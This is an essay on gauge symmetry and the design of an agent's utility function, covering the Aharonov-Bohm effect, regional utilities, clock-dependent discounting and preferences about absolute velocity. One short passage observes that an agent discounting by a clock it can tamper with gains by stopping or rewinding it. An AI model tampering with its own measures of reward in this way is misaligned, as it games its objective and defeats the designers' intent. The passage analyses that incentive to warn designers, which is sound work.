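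Early experiments left room for doubt, because real solenoids have ends and some of their field leaks out. In 1986 Akira Tonomura and colleagues instead used a tiny ring-shaped magnet, whose field runs around inside the ring. They covered it with niobium and then copper, and cooled it until the niobium became superconducting. The superconductor confined the field, while the metal layers prevented electrons from reaching it. They then compared electrons that passed through the hole of the ring with those that passed outside it. A superconductor that encloses magnetic flux restricts it to whole multiples of h/2e, so the interference fringes should shift by either nothing or half a spacing. They observed both results, in different magnets.

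### Three readings of the effect

If only field strengths are real, the field inside the solenoid acts at a distance on the electron outside it. *The Aharonov-Bohm effect in a closed flux line* (2022) reports that Aharonov called the effect nonlocal in 1983, but that the local interpretation is much more popular. Wallace finds action at a distance doubly embarrassing here because the equations look local, except that they couple the electron to the potential instead of the magnetic field.

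In the theories of the nuclear forces, field strength can fail to determine a potential up to gauge transformations, even on a plane without holes. Gomes gives two SU(2) potentials that have the same field strength everywhere on such a plane, although no gauge transformation relates them. A utility that depends only on field strength must give them the same value. A regional utility can still distinguish these two potentials, because the covariant derivative of the field strength is zero for one and not for the other.

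The second reading, which Richard Healey prefers, takes the holonomies of all loops as basic. These determine the potential up to a gauge transformation. If **A** and **A**′ have the same integral round every loop, the integral of **A** − **A**′ from a fixed point to **x** doesn't depend on the route. It therefore defines a function of **x** whose gradient is **A** − **A**′, so the two potentials are related by a gauge transformation.

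The drawback of treating loop integrals as the physical quantities is that the theory is not *separable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a theory as separable if the states of any regions that cover a larger region determine the state of the larger region. Suppose two regions without holes cover a ring around the solenoid. Whatever the flux Φ, the integral around every loop inside either region is zero, but the integral around the whole ring is Φ. As Wallace explains, the magnetic field inside a region without holes determines every loop integral there, but a hole allows holonomies that the parts don't determine. *Is the world made of loops?* (2013) finds no good reason to prefer the loop reading to one based on potentials.

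Potentials are separable, since the potentials on two regions determine the potential on their union. But no experiment can distinguish a potential from its gauge transforms, which differ in where the electrons acquire the phase difference. For example, the two beams contribute equally in one gauge, while the left beam contributes the whole difference in another. Wallace adds that declaring one gauge to be the true one would not make the account fully local, because nobody could discover the true potential in a region from within that region, even in principle.

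Gomes replies that the phase difference doesn't arise anywhere, and that this is less strange than it sounds. If we cut a wedge of angle θ out of a paper disc and join the edges, we get a cone that is flat everywhere except at the tip. If we then carry an arrow round the tip without turning it relative to the paper, it still comes back rotated by θ.

Adding up regional scores is easier for the cone than for the solenoid. A circle at distance r from the tip bends by 1/r per unit of length and has length (2π − θ)r, so its total bending is 2π − θ. We can measure the bending in each region and add the results to find θ. We can't do the same for the electron's phase, because the direction of the electron's path provides no standard for measuring it. Gomes considers a related objection from Jeeva Anandan and replies that, for a real particle's spin, the path's direction fixes only one of the components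 that can rotate.

### Why regional scores cannot depend on the flux

The same failure of separability limits which utilities an agent can have, under four assumptions:

- The description covers only the potential in a ring around the solenoid, where the magnetic field is zero.
- The regions that divide the ring have no holes. For example, they may be a left half and a right half that overlap slightly at both ends.
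- The total utility is the sum of one term for each region, which depends only on the potential there.
- Each term is invariant under every gauge transformation of its region.

As on an arc of a circle, a gauge transformation can reduce the potential in the left half to zero, because the field is zero there and no loop surrounds the solenoid. Physicists call such a potential *pure gauge*. By invariance, the left half has the same utility as if its potential were zero, and so does the right half. The total is

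U(**A**) = u_left(0) + u_right(0),

whatever the flux. An agent with this utility must be indifferent between no flux and a flux of h/2e, even though electrons sent round the ring would make the centre of the screen bright in one case and dark in the other. The same holds if the agent multiplies the regional scores or combines them in any other way, because neither score changes with the flux.

The simplest solution is to give up the first assumption and include the solenoid. The flux is then the integral of the magnetic field over the solenoid's cross-section, which is a sum of local, invariant terms. A physicist who explains the fringes by this field alone has to accept action at a distance. This problem doesn't arise for values, because a utility function can depend on the field without any account of how the solenoid affects the electrons. But the agent must be able to find out what is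 happening inside the solenoid.

We could also give up the fourth assumption and require only that the total be invariant. The flux is the integral of **A** along the left half of a loop plus the integral along the right half. Each integral depends on the gauge, but their sum is unchanged by any gauge transformation whose phase doesn't wind round the ring. However, nothing outside the solenoid distinguishes two fluxes that differ by h/e, so a utility that concerns only the ring should repeat whenever the flux increases by h/e. The flux doesn't repeat in this way, but the cosine of the phase shift does. If a and b are the contributions of the left and right halves to the phase shift, this cosine is cos(a + b), which is not a sum of one term for each half.

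| a | b | cos(a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | π | −1 |
| π | 0 | −1 |
| π | π | 1 |

The last column can't be written as f(a) + g(b) for any functions f and g. If it could, its first and last entries would have the same total as the middle two, because each pair uses every value of a and b once, but the totals are 2 and −2.

No other continuous function of the phase shift can be written as such a sum either, unless it is constant. If one could, adding a given amount to either a or b would change the function's value by the same amount, whatever a and b were. The function would therefore change at a constant rate, and because it is periodic, that rate would have to be zero.

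### Including the charged matter

Wallace thinks the usual choice between three unattractive readings comes from leaving out half of the physics. A gauge transformation changes both the potential and the charged field ψ, so some invariant quantities belong to the pair and to neither field alone. In units where ħ = 1, write ψ = ρ exp(iφ) and let q be the field's charge. A gauge transformation with parameter θ adds qθ to φ and subtracts ∇θ from **A**, so it leaves both of these unchanged:

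ρ and **w** = **A** + ∇φ/q.

Both depend only on the fields in the immediate neighbourhood of a point. Where ψ is never zero, they also describe the pair completely. If two pairs have the same ρ and **w**, the difference between their phases defines a gauge transformation from one to the other. The integral of **w** round the solenoid is

∮ **w**·d**x** = Φ + 2πn/q,

where n is the number of times the phase of ψ winds round the loop. The quantity **w** therefore determines the flux up to multiples of 2π/q, which is all that the fringes reveal.

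A gauge transformation can still set the potential in the left half to zero, but it also changes the phase of ψ there. The first assumption, that the description covers only the potential, is the one that fails.

Suppose, for example, that one particle of mass m moves on a thin ring of length ℓ. Its kinetic energy is the integral of |(∇ + iq**A**)ψ|²/2m, which is a sum of invariant regional terms. If the particle is spread evenly and its phase changes at a constant rate, the energy is

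(qΦ + 2πn)²/(2mℓ²).

The lowest possible energy is 0 without flux and π²/(2mℓ²) with half a flux quantum. An agent that wants low energy can therefore score each half of the ring separately, and its total score will depend on the flux.

Matter makes the situation separable, but it doesn't turn every utility into a sum over regions. If a and b are the integrals of q**w** along the two halves, both are now invariant, and together they determine cos(qΦ) = cos(a + b). An agent that values this cosine can therefore calculate it from facts about each half, but the table shows that it can't do so by adding a score for the left half to a score for the right half.

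### Where the matter runs out

The phase φ is undefined where ψ is zero, and Wallace works out exactly when this makes separability fail again. Suppose two states of the ring look the same in each half, so that one gauge transformation relates them on the left and another on the right. Where the halves overlap, both transformations must change **A** in the same way, so their phase factors can differ only by a constant on each piece of the overlap. They must also change ψ in the same way, so the factors are equal throughout any piece where ψ is non-zero at some point. Separability therefore fails only if the overlap has more than one piece and ψ is zero throughout at least one of them.

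Wallace considers this condition unphysical. A field as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is enough to avoid it, and a theorem of quantum mechanics implies that a particle's wave function can be exactly zero throughout a region for at most an instant.

This answer is less reassuring for an agent's values than for physics. When ψ is zero throughout the ring, only the potential is left, and regional scores again can't depend on the flux. If the regional utilities are continuous at ψ = 0, their dependence on the flux must therefore shrink to zero as ψ does. The kinetic energy meets this condition because it contains a factor of ρ². A utility such as −∫|**w**|² d**x** has no such factor, so it stays just as sensitive to the phase when the field is too weak to detect, and it is undefined when ρ is zero. Wallace says that using the matter field as the reference for phases seems rather arbitrary where that field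 is negligible. This is the case when an agent has to decide how to set the solenoid before any electrons arrive.

François raises a different limitation, which is that Wallace's division of ψ into a size and a phase works for a field with one complex component, but electrons need a *spinor* field, which has several. François argues that the only dressing for spinors is nonlocal, and concludes that the Aharonov–Bohm effect reveals nonlocal properties in that theory. Wallace thinks that local choices of phase generally exist for spinors too, though they are awkward and there may be no most natural one. An agent may not need to settle this, because |(∇ + iq**A**)ψ|² is local and invariant for spinors too, and the agent can use it directly in regional scores.

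### Comparing the alternatives

The table lists four utilities that depend on the flux. The second is dressed in the sense that it uses the potential in Coulomb gauge.

| Utility | Does it need matter in the ring? | Is it a sum over regions? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over loops, such as cos(qΦ) | no | no | evaluating it requires the whole loop |
| Dressed, −∫\|**A**\|² d**x** in Coulomb gauge | no | only in form | regional scores depend on distant currents |
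| Matter and field together, −∫ρ²\|**w**\|² d**x** | yes | yes | the dependence on flux fades with the matter |
| The flux inside the solenoid | no | yes, outside the ring | the agent must have access to the solenoid |

A utility over loops is the most direct way to express preferences about what can be observed in the fringes. But its designer can't choose targets for all loops independently, because the integral round a large loop must equal the sum of the integrals round the smaller loops that make it up. A designer who overlooked this could set targets that can't all be met, as can also happen with the ten distances between five particles. The number of independent facts can still be small. For example, if k solenoids stand in a plane and the field is zero everywhere else, their k fluxes determine every loop integral outside them.

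Loop utilities also depend on which transformations count as redundant. Wallace points out that if the only matter is classical, such as charged dust, adding any curl-free field to **A** leaves the laws unchanged, even one with a nonzero integral around the solenoid. If all these changes are redundant, holonomies are not invariant, and an agent that cares only about what happens in the ring has no reason to care about the flux. Gomes disagrees about the physics and regards the phase as a property of the classical electromagnetic field, even though detecting it takes a quantum experiment.

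The dressed utility is an integral over points, but the score at each point depends on magnetic flux elsewhere. The Coulomb-gauge potential at distance r from a solenoid has size Φ/(2πr), and the potentials of several solenoids add as vectors. Suppose two parallel solenoids with the same flux stand on opposite sides of a point, at equal distances from it. Their potentials cancel at that point, so switching on the second solenoid improves the score there, although no measurement confined to the point's neighbourhood could detect the change. An agent that used these scores to decide which region needed attention would be misled. This utility also distinguishes fluxes that differ by h/e, which is reasonable only for an agent that cares about the solenoid itself.

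### Evaluating and dividing a nonlocal utility

An agent can normally improve its estimate of a total by inspecting one part, but with a loop utility this may not help. If the ring contains no matter, a complete survey of the invariant facts in either half gives the same result for every flux. To learn about the flux, the agent has to send something round the whole loop.

With matter present, the agent can measure a and b separately, but measuring one may still be useless without measuring the other. If b is equally likely to be 0 or π, the expected value of cos(a + b) is 0 whatever a is. Learning a alone therefore can't help the agent decide whether to exchange the outcome for a guaranteed utility, but if it learns both, it knows which is better.

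Dividing the work between two agents is also difficult. Suppose one controls a and the other controls b. Changing a from 0 to π raises the cosine from −1 to 1 if b is π, and lowers it from 1 to −1 if b is 0. No score based on the left half alone can reward the change in the first case and penalise it in the second. The agents can solve this by telling each other their phases, one number each. With more regions, they can pass a running total round the ring. If there is no matter, a and b depend on the gauge, so the agents must first agree on how their descriptions match at both joints.

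## Time: values over histories when the time parameter is redundant

A utility function can add up scores over time instead of over regions of space. It usually also discounts them, so that later scores count for less. Discounting requires a time parameter, and in some theories, including general relativity, that parameter is as arbitrary as the choice of origin on a line.

### A free particle with an arbitrary time label

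A free particle of mass m on a line has position q at time t, and its motion follows from an action, the integral of ½m(dq/dt)² over t. We can also treat t as a variable like q and write both as functions of a label s, which only numbers the stages of the history. With a prime for the derivative with respect to s, the action becomes

S = ∫ ½m(q′)²/t′ ds.

If we replace s with any other increasing label, S stays the same, because the changes in q′, t′ and ds cancel. This property is *reparametrization invariance*. It forces the Hamiltonian, which normally produces change over time, to vanish:

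1. The momentum that belongs to q is p = mq′/t′, and the one that belongs to t is p_t = −½m(q′/t′)².
2. Both depend only on the ratio q′/t′, so they satisfy C = p_t + p²/2m = 0. This is the *Hamiltonian constraint*.
3. The Hamiltonian is pq′ + p_t t′ − ½m(q′)²/t′, which equals t′C. It is therefore zero on every history the laws allow.
4. If we choose labels with t′ = 1, any quantity f changes at the rate df/ds = {f, C}, where the braces are the Poisson bracket. For example, t grows at rate 1 and q at rate p/m.

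As Höhn, Smith and Lock (2019) explain in *The Trinity of Relational Quantum Dynamics*, C both moves the particle along its history and generates the gauge transformations that correspond to relabelling. Each gauge orbit is therefore a whole history. A quantity F is invariant only if {F, C} = 0 wherever C = 0, so an invariant F never changes along a history. The momentum p and the position at t = 0, q − pt/m, meet this condition, but the present position q does not.

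The same reasoning applies to general relativity when space has no boundary, and it seems to imply that nothing physical ever changes. This is the *problem of time*, which Karel Kuchař and Christopher Isham reviewed in 1992. In *Canonical Quantum Gravity and the Problem of Time*, Isham traces it to a conflict between quantum theory, which assumes a fixed time outside the system, and general relativity, whose laws keep their form under any smooth change of spacetime coordinates. When general relativity is quantized, the constraint replaces the usual equation for how a state changes with time, so the state appears not to change.

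For the particle, a utility function on instantaneous states must give every state in a history the same value, so an invariant utility function cannot reward the particle for being at q = 0 now. A utility function on whole histories can still reward many things, as long as it does not depend on the labels.

### Discounting by the label

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 at s = 1 or a reward of 12 at s = 2, and its discount factor is 0.8 per unit of s. The rewards are worth 8 and 7.68, so it chooses the first. Halving every label changes only the numbering of the stages, but the rewards now arrive at s = ½ and s = 1. Their values become 8.94 and 9.6, so the agent chooses the second.

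With a continuous reward rate r, the utility ∫ 0.8^s r ds depends on the label s through both the discount and ds. Removing the discount doesn't fix this, because doubling the labels doubles ∫ r ds. Some utilities need no clock, such as the undiscounted sum of separate rewards, the largest value q reaches, or the total distance ∫ |q′| ds, but none of them can express a preference for having something sooner.

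To do that, we can replace the label with the reading T of a physical clock:

U = ∫ 0.8^T(s) r(s) T′(s) ds,

where r is now the reward per unit of clock reading. Since T′ds = dT, this has the same value under every labelling. In the particle's case t can serve as the clock, because we have made it one of the variables.

### Relational observables

In *Partial observables*, Rovelli calls a quantity a *partial observable* if a measuring procedure assigns it a number, and a *complete observable* if the theory can predict its value or, in quantum theory, the probabilities of its possible values. For example, the angles of the Sun and Venus above the horizon are partial observables. Neither is predictable alone, but astronomers can predict the angle of Venus when the Sun is at 5 degrees. The complete observable is a relation between the two angles.

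Dittrich (2004), in *Partial and Complete Observables for Hamiltonian Constrained Systems*, gives the general construction. Start from any state x, follow the flow that C generates until the clock T reads τ, and record the value of f there. The result is the *relational observable* F(τ), the value of f when T reads τ. For the free particle, with f = q and T = t,

F(τ) = q + (p/m)(τ − t).

F(τ) is invariant because starting from another state on the same history changes how far we follow the flow, but not where we stop. For a fixed τ, F(τ) is constant along a history, but its values for different τ together describe the particle's motion. F(τ) is another example of dressing, with a clock as the reference. A discounted utility can then be the integral of 0.8^τ r(F(τ)) over τ, which does not involve s.

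*In Search of Cosmic Time* (2024) contrasts Rovelli's view that partial observables are measurable with Thomas Thiemann's view that even a clock's pointer is a complete observable. *What is the connection between quantum relationality and symmetry-based relationality?* (2026) offers a way to accept both. When scientists measure the distance between two bodies, the distance is a partial observable, but they learn its value relative to the laboratory clock, and that relative value is a complete observable. They usually leave the clock out of the description. Designers who write a utility function for sensor readings may also leave it out, and then someone has to find out which clock they meant.

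The partial observables are also still useful after we compute the complete ones. According to *How do we Observe Relational Observables?* (2024), Rovelli later described them as "handles" through which systems can couple. If we add a new clock, the particle's position at a given reading of that clock is a new complete observable, and the complete observables of the particle alone and the clock alone do not determine it.

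General relativity needs many more clocks. Gryb and Thébault compare spacetime to a loaf of bread that we can cut into irregular slices, where each slice is space at one moment. We can shift a slice forwards in one place and not in another, so a single clock does not fix the slice. Dittrich's construction uses infinitely many clock variables, enough to locate the whole slice. Dittrich's *Partial and Complete Observables for Canonical General Relativity* shows that for some choices of partial observables the calculation involves only one constraint, which makes it more practical. A utility function that discounts rewards in distant places also needs a rule for how clock readings in different places correspond.

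### The Page–Wootters construction

In 1983 Don Page and William Wootters proposed a quantum version, in which time is the correlation between a clock and everything else. Let the clock have Hamiltonian H_C and the rest of the system H_S, and suppose they do not interact. The total state |Ψ⟩ satisfies

(H_C + H_S)|Ψ⟩ = 0,

so it does not evolve. Let |τ⟩ be the state in which the clock reads τ, where H_C turns each clock state into later ones. The state of the system given that the clock reads τ is |ψ(τ)⟩ = ⟨τ|Ψ⟩. In units where ħ = 1,

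i d|ψ(τ)⟩/dτ = −⟨τ|H_C|Ψ⟩ = ⟨τ|H_S|Ψ⟩ = H_S|ψ(τ)⟩.

The first step uses how the clock states change with τ, and the second uses the constraint. The result is the ordinary Schrödinger equation, with the clock reading in place of an external time.

For example, let the system have two energy levels, 0 and 1, and let the total state pair them with clock energies 0 and −1 in equal amounts. Given the reading τ, the system's state is proportional to |0⟩ + e^(−iτ)|1⟩. The probability of finding it in the state it had at τ = 0 is cos²(τ/2), which rises and falls as the clock advances. If an agent receives reward at a rate equal to this probability, its discounted total from τ = 0 onwards is

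∫₀^∞ 0.8^τ cos²(τ/2) dτ ≈ 2.35.

Höhn and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved clocks that do not interact with the system, this construction and relational observables describe the same quantum theory. An agent can therefore calculate expected rewards in whichever form is easier.

### Two clocks and opposite choices

A clock makes the utility invariant, but its ranking of outcomes can depend on the clock. Suppose an agent can choose one of two rewards and discounts by 0.8 per unit of clock time. Clocks A and B both start at 0.

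| Reward | Reading of A | Value by A | Reading of B | Value by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4.10 |
| 12 | 2 | 7.68 | 4.2 | 4.70 |

The agent chooses a reward of 10 if it uses clock A and 12 if it uses clock B. Waiting for the larger reward is worthwhile if the extra delay is less than ln 1.2/ln 1.25, or about 0.82 units. The extra delay is 1 unit on A and 0.2 units on B.

Two accurate clocks can disagree. Rovelli describes one on a satellite and another at the base that launched it. General relativity predicts how their readings correspond, but it does not make either reading the independent variable. The discrepancy is far smaller than in the table, though the theory allows it to be large.

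We can translate A's utility into B's readings without changing any choice. If both clocks run evenly before the first reward and between the two rewards, the discount factor per unit of B is 0.8^(1/4), or about 0.95, up to reading 4, and 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, after that. It would be a mistake to change the clock and keep the factor 0.8, so an instruction to discount by 0.8 per unit of time is incomplete unless it specifies the clock.

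The reason for discounting often identifies the right clock. Suppose a machine must survive to collect the reward, and it has a 0.8 chance of surviving each further unit of wear. If A measures wear, the expected rewards are 8 and 7.68, and B is irrelevant. If the agent discounts because it could invest the reward and earn interest, the right clock is the calendar the bank uses. If the agent is just impatient, its designers have to decide whose experience of waiting counts. For an agent that travels, the right clock could be the proper time along its own path, which Isham notes is invariant when physical events mark the path's ends.

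A reward can have a definite time relative to one quantum clock but not another. Höhn and colleagues consider a clock B that is in a superposition of two readings relative to clock A. Relative to B, the rest of the system is in a superposition of two stages of its evolution. Suppose a reward of 10 arrives when A reads 3, and B then reads 2 or 4 with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.8 per unit of time, discounting by A gives 5.12. Discounting by B gives the average of 6.4 and 4.10, which is 5.25.

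### Clocks that stop or run backwards

The phrase "when T reads τ" picks out one moment only if T reaches τ once. Dittrich requires T to be invertible along the history, or f to have the same value whenever T returns to the same reading. In one of her examples, the constraint generates rotations of the plane, the clock is the coordinate q₁ and f is the coordinate q₂. On a circle of radius R, q₁ reads τ at two points, so F(τ) = ±√(R² − τ²). In another example, both the clock and f oscillate, and if their frequencies have an irrational ratio, a single reading is compatible with infinitely many values of f. Each branch is still invariant, but an agent that rewards "q₂ when q₁ reads τ" hasn't specified a branch.

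Everyday clocks repeat too, and we use calendars to count their cycles. But a calendar doesn't help if the agent can tamper with the clock. If the agent discounts by the reading itself, stopping the clock keeps later rewards from losing value, and turning it back to −10 before collecting a reward multiplies the reward's value by 0.8⁻¹⁰, or about 9.3. The utility function still rewards sabotage even though it is invariant under relabelling. It is safer to choose a clock that the agent can't affect.

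The clock must also exist in every outcome the agent compares. Isham mentions that the cosmic background radiation could define a universal time, but says that theorists have little interest in this because they want one theory for all possible universes. An agent choosing between rewards on Earth needs less generality, since all its options include the same radiation.

In quantum theory no clock is perfect, because a clock that can run forwards and whose energy has a lower limit must also have some probability of running backwards. Isham gives William Unruh and Robert Wald's 1989 proof. The lower limit makes the probability amplitude for a backward step an analytic function of time. If that amplitude were zero at all later times, it would be zero at all times, which would rule out forward steps as well.

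Höhn and colleagues avoid this conclusion by dropping the assumption that different readings are perfectly distinguishable. They assign probabilities to readings with a *positive operator-valued measure*, a general kind of quantum measurement, and require the distribution to shift forwards by t when time t passes. This gives a consistent monotonic clock whose readings are somewhat uncertain.

Their method does not yet cover clocks that interact with the system and turn back as a result, though they expect such clocks in generic models of gravity. *Phase time and Ehrenfest's theorem in relativistic quantum mechanics and quantum gravity* (2024) compares this to the Gribov problem, because a clock is a gauge condition and in general no single gauge condition works everywhere. Höhn and colleagues suggest changing to another clock before the first one turns back.

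A utility depends on when the agent switches clocks. Suppose the agent uses A until it reads 1 and then continues with B, carrying over the discount already accumulated. The reward of 10 is worth 8. The reward of 12 arrives 0.2 units of B later, so it is worth 12 × 0.8^1.2, or about 9.18, instead of the 7.68 it had under A alone. The designer therefore has to justify the switch as well as the two clocks.

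### Whether all clocks give the same theory

Isham's list of difficulties includes the *multiple-choice problem*, in which quantum theories based on different internal times may disagree, with nothing to show which is correct. Höhn and colleagues reply that, in the models they treat, different clocks give different descriptions of one underlying state. They call this state "clock-neutral" because it describes the physics before anyone has chosen a clock, and they derive explicit transformations from one clock's description to another's. The descriptions are globally equivalent only if every clock involved is monotonic.

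Even where this succeeds, it does not settle which reward to choose. The agent that uses A and the one that uses B agree on every prediction, including all four readings in the table. Their rankings differ because they apply the factor 0.8 to different intervals, just as different gauges gave different rankings of three bodies on a line.

### Kuchař's criticisms of Page–Wootters

An agent that plans ahead needs probabilities that connect two clock readings, such as the probability of finding a particle at q′ when the clock reads 2, given that it was found at q when the clock read 1. Kuchař objected that the Page–Wootters construction gets these probabilities wrong. The obvious calculation applies the condition "at q when the clock reads 1" to |Ψ⟩ and then applies the second condition to the result. But the state produced by the first condition no longer satisfies the constraint, and the formula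 implies that the particle never moves, so an agent that relied on it would conclude that waiting never changes anything.

Höhn and colleagues replace each condition with the corresponding relational observable. In terms of the original formula, this amounts to restoring the constraint between the two conditions. The probability becomes

|⟨q′|U(τ′ − τ)|q⟩|²,

where U is the system's ordinary time evolution. This is the standard quantum answer, and it needs neither an ideal clock nor any extra systems. Kuchař had foreseen a repair of this kind, but declined to discuss its shortcomings until someone seriously proposed it.

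Kuchař also objected that even a single condition violates the constraint, because the operator for "the clock reads τ and the particle is at q" does not commute with it. Höhn and colleagues answer that this operator is only the gauge-fixed form of an invariant observable, whose expected value equals the resulting probability, so Kuchař mistook a choice of gauge for a violation. This seems right, and Wallace defends the potential in Coulomb gauge in the same way. Kuchař's remaining criticism was that the construction gives the wrong probabilities for the position of a relativistic particle. Höhn and colleagues address this in a companion article with a different kind of clock measurement, which yields a localization probability that physicists already use.

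These replies assume that the clock and the system do not interact. In a laboratory, one can keep the clock far from the system, but in cosmology the clock may be the universe's size, which cannot be separated from the system in this way.

### Whether change is gauge at all

In *Time Remains*, Gryb and Thébault (2014) reject the claim that created the problem, that moving along a history only changes the description. They hold that only the labels on states are redundant, and that succession is absolute even though duration is relative. *The role of time in relational quantum theories* (2011) similarly describes the Hamiltonian constraints of general relativity as partly dynamical and partly symmetry-generating, so that the usual methods for removing gauge freedom remove too much.

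Their main objection to the view that change is only correlation is that it does not allow states to follow one another in a definite order, which they consider essential to time. They illustrate how radical the view is with a pendulum that swings in one dimension. If the pendulum is the only thing in the world, its position has nothing else to correlate with, so the view implies that it is stationary. A utility function could then not rank a swinging pendulum above a still one. This counts against the correlation view as an account of what change is, but it matters less to an agent's choices, because an agent that watches a pendulum has a memory or a processor that also changes and can serve as a clock.

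If Gryb and Thébault are right, a utility function may assign different values to different stages of one history, and it may depend on which stages lie between which others. Discounting by the time parameter itself is still inadmissible, because duration remains relative. The succession of stages they describe also has no preferred direction, so an agent that prefers improvement to decline needs something more to distinguish past from future, such as the growth of entropy or the accumulation of records.

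To apply this view to gravity, they use *shape dynamics*, a reformulation of general relativity that replaces the freedom to slice spacetime in different ways with a freedom to rescale lengths from place to place. Time can then be relabelled only for the whole of space at once, so a single clock could serve for rewards everywhere. But if local sizes are redundant, a utility that rewards large volumes is inadmissible unless it compares them with something else, as in Barbour's shape space.

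## When the thing valued seems to be surplus structure

An agent can want something that, as far as we know from physics, doesn't exist. Suppose a traveller drifting in deep space wants to be absolutely at rest. We could add the Sun or a nearby space station to her description, as we added the wall beside the vase, but she says that rest relative to either is not what she wants. If spacetime is Galilean, there is no fact about whether she is absolutely at rest.

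There are two arguments that she should be indifferent to her absolute velocity, one based on a claim about what exists and the other on a claim about what matters.

### The identity argument

The identity argument has two premises:

1. Utility attaches to situations, so two descriptions of one situation must have the same utility.
2. If two descriptions differ only by a boost of everything in the universe, they describe one situation.

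It follows that U(gx) = U(x) for every boost g. The traveller's utility is −v², where v is her absolute velocity along some line. A boost can turn any v into any other, so a function of v alone satisfies this equation only if it is constant.

To keep her wish, she has to deny one of the premises. Denying the first is difficult, because nobody can strictly prefer a thing to itself. If x and gx both describe situation S, and U(x) is greater than U(gx), she prefers S to S. People sometimes appear to have such preferences. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, but only because he didn't know they were the same woman. Someone who accepts premise 2 can't explain her preference that way. She might enjoy writing "0" in the velocity column of her log, but then she is comparing situations in which the log has different entries, and she can get the entry she wants by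 choosing her coordinates.

The second premise is more open to dispute. Ehrenfels quotes two theses from Wallace that would support it. The first is that if any model in a symmetry-related family successfully represents a system, so do all the others. The second is that if a symmetry is not an automorphism of the structures used to define a theory's models, some of that structure is redundant and we can remove it without loss. Even motivationalists such as Ehrenfels can accept the premise, because Galilean spacetime supplies the replacement theory they ask for. Before anyone had thought of Galilean spacetime, a traveller who wanted to be at rest in Newton's absolute space would not have been making an obvious mistake.

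She could also insist today that Newton was right about absolute space. In that case the identity argument doesn't apply to her, because she thinks x and gx describe different situations.

### The argument from undetectability

Someone who believes in absolute space needs a different argument for indifference:

1. Every possible observation is compatible with every absolute velocity.
2. A difference that nobody could ever detect does not matter.

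She should therefore be indifferent between situations that differ only in absolute velocity, even if they really are different situations.

People usually state the first premise as the claim that nobody can measure absolute velocity. *Measuring Absolute Velocity* disputes this, arguing that the philosopher John Roberts's earlier argument for the claim uses an inadequate analysis of measurement. It proposes another analysis, on which absolute velocity is measured in at least one Newtonian world. Even if this is right, it doesn't help the traveller much, because boosting everything in that world gives another Newtonian world in which every instrument shows the same reading but every absolute velocity is different. She can't tell from the reading which of the two worlds she is in, whether or not the reading counts as a measurement. Premise 1 therefore avoids the word "measure".

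The second premise is a judgment about value, and some well-known cases seem to count against it. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank without knowing it. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to write the novel and not just have the experience of writing it. Many also think that a man's life goes worse if his wife and friends secretly despise him, even if he never finds out. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky takes for granted that we want our friends to be happy and that, other things being equal, we would not settle for being deceived into thinking they are.

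These cases refute the principle that what a person can't detect can't matter to them. But somebody can detect each of the differences involved. A technician can see the tank, and the friends know what they say about the man. Even if every witness dies, people could once have overheard the betrayal. The happiness of people so far away that no signal from them will ever reach us may also matter to us, but they can detect it themselves. Absolute rest is different because nobody could detect it by any method. Deception is also part of what seems bad about the tank and the betrayal, but letting a traveller drift through absolute space involves no deception.

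These cases therefore neither refute Premise 2 nor support it. Someone who already cares about things beyond their own experience could reasonably ask why they shouldn't also care about things beyond anyone's experience. Caring about such things isn't contradictory, so a believer in absolute space can reject the argument from undetectability without making a logical error.

### What the preference does in practice

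Suppose the traveller rejects both arguments and acts on her wish. Her present absolute velocity is v, and she can fire an engine to change it by d, so her utility is −(v + d)². She doesn't know v. If her probability distribution for it has mean m and variance s², her expected utility is

E[−(v + d)²] = −(m + d)² − s².

The variance is the same whatever she does, so her best choice is d = −m.

Observations depend only on how bodies move relative to one another. If her prior treats v as independent of those relative motions, any evidence e has the same probability p(e | v) for every v. Bayes's theorem then gives p(v | e) = p(v), so evidence never changes m, and her prior alone determines how long she fires the engine.

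A prior can also connect absolute velocity with relative motion, as Newton did when he took the centre of gravity of the solar system to be at rest. Let w be the Sun's absolute velocity and u the traveller's velocity relative to the Sun, so that v = u + w. She can measure u, and her best choice is

d = −u − E(w),

where E(w) is her expected value of w. If she expects the Sun to be at rest, she brings herself to rest relative to the Sun. If she expects it to be moving at 10 km/s, she ends up moving at −10 km/s relative to it. Measuring u is now useful, but each of her observations would have been the same for any value of w if everything else had moved along with the Sun. Only her prior favours one value over another.

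The choice has practical consequences. Suppose m is 30 km/s and fuel reduces her utility by ½d². Her best choice is then d = −20, which raises her expected utility from −900 to −300, leaving out s². A second traveller has the same utility function, evidence and variance, but her prior has a mean of 0. By her calculation, the same burn would lower expected utility from 0 to −600. No observation could settle their disagreement about whether the burn is worth the fuel.

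The first traveller would also pay a lot for information she can't get. If fuel were free, learning v exactly would raise her expected utility by s², so the less certain she is, the more she would pay for an instrument that showed her absolute velocity. Any instrument sold to her for this purpose would be a fraud or, at best, would measure her velocity relative to some other body.

She can't avoid relying on a prior by treating all velocities as equally likely, because no probability distribution does this. If she spreads her probability evenly from −L to L, her best choice is d = 0. If she spreads it evenly from −L to 2L, her best choice is d = −L/2, whose magnitude grows without limit as L does.

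Her behaviour also doesn't reveal that she wants absolute rest. Suppose another agent wants an absolute velocity of k, so that its utility is −(v + d − k)². Its best choice is d = k − m. Adding the same amount to k and m doesn't change this choice, so an agent that wants absolute rest and expects to be moving at 30 km/s acts exactly like one that wants to move at −30 km/s and expects to be at rest. Both also act like an agent that simply wants to move at −30 km/s relative to its present motion. Boosts do not affect that preference, and it explains the choice without a belief in absolute space.

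### Four responses

The traveller could respond to these difficulties in four ways. To compare them, suppose she is drifting alongside a space station, both are moving at 30 km/s relative to the Sun, and she expects the Sun's absolute velocity to be −10 km/s, so m is 20. The table ignores fuel.

| Response | Corresponding strategy | Best change in velocity | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become indifferent | quotienting | any | the whole wish |
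| Measure from the station | gauge fixing or dressing | 0 | the demand that rest be absolute |
| Measure from the Sun | gauge fixing or dressing | −30 km/s | the demand that rest be absolute |
| Treat the wish as confused | sophistication | undecided until she works out what she wanted | the belief that the wish had a definite content |
| Keep absolute rest as real | none, since boosts no longer count as redundant | −20 km/s | any way to learn whether she has succeeded |

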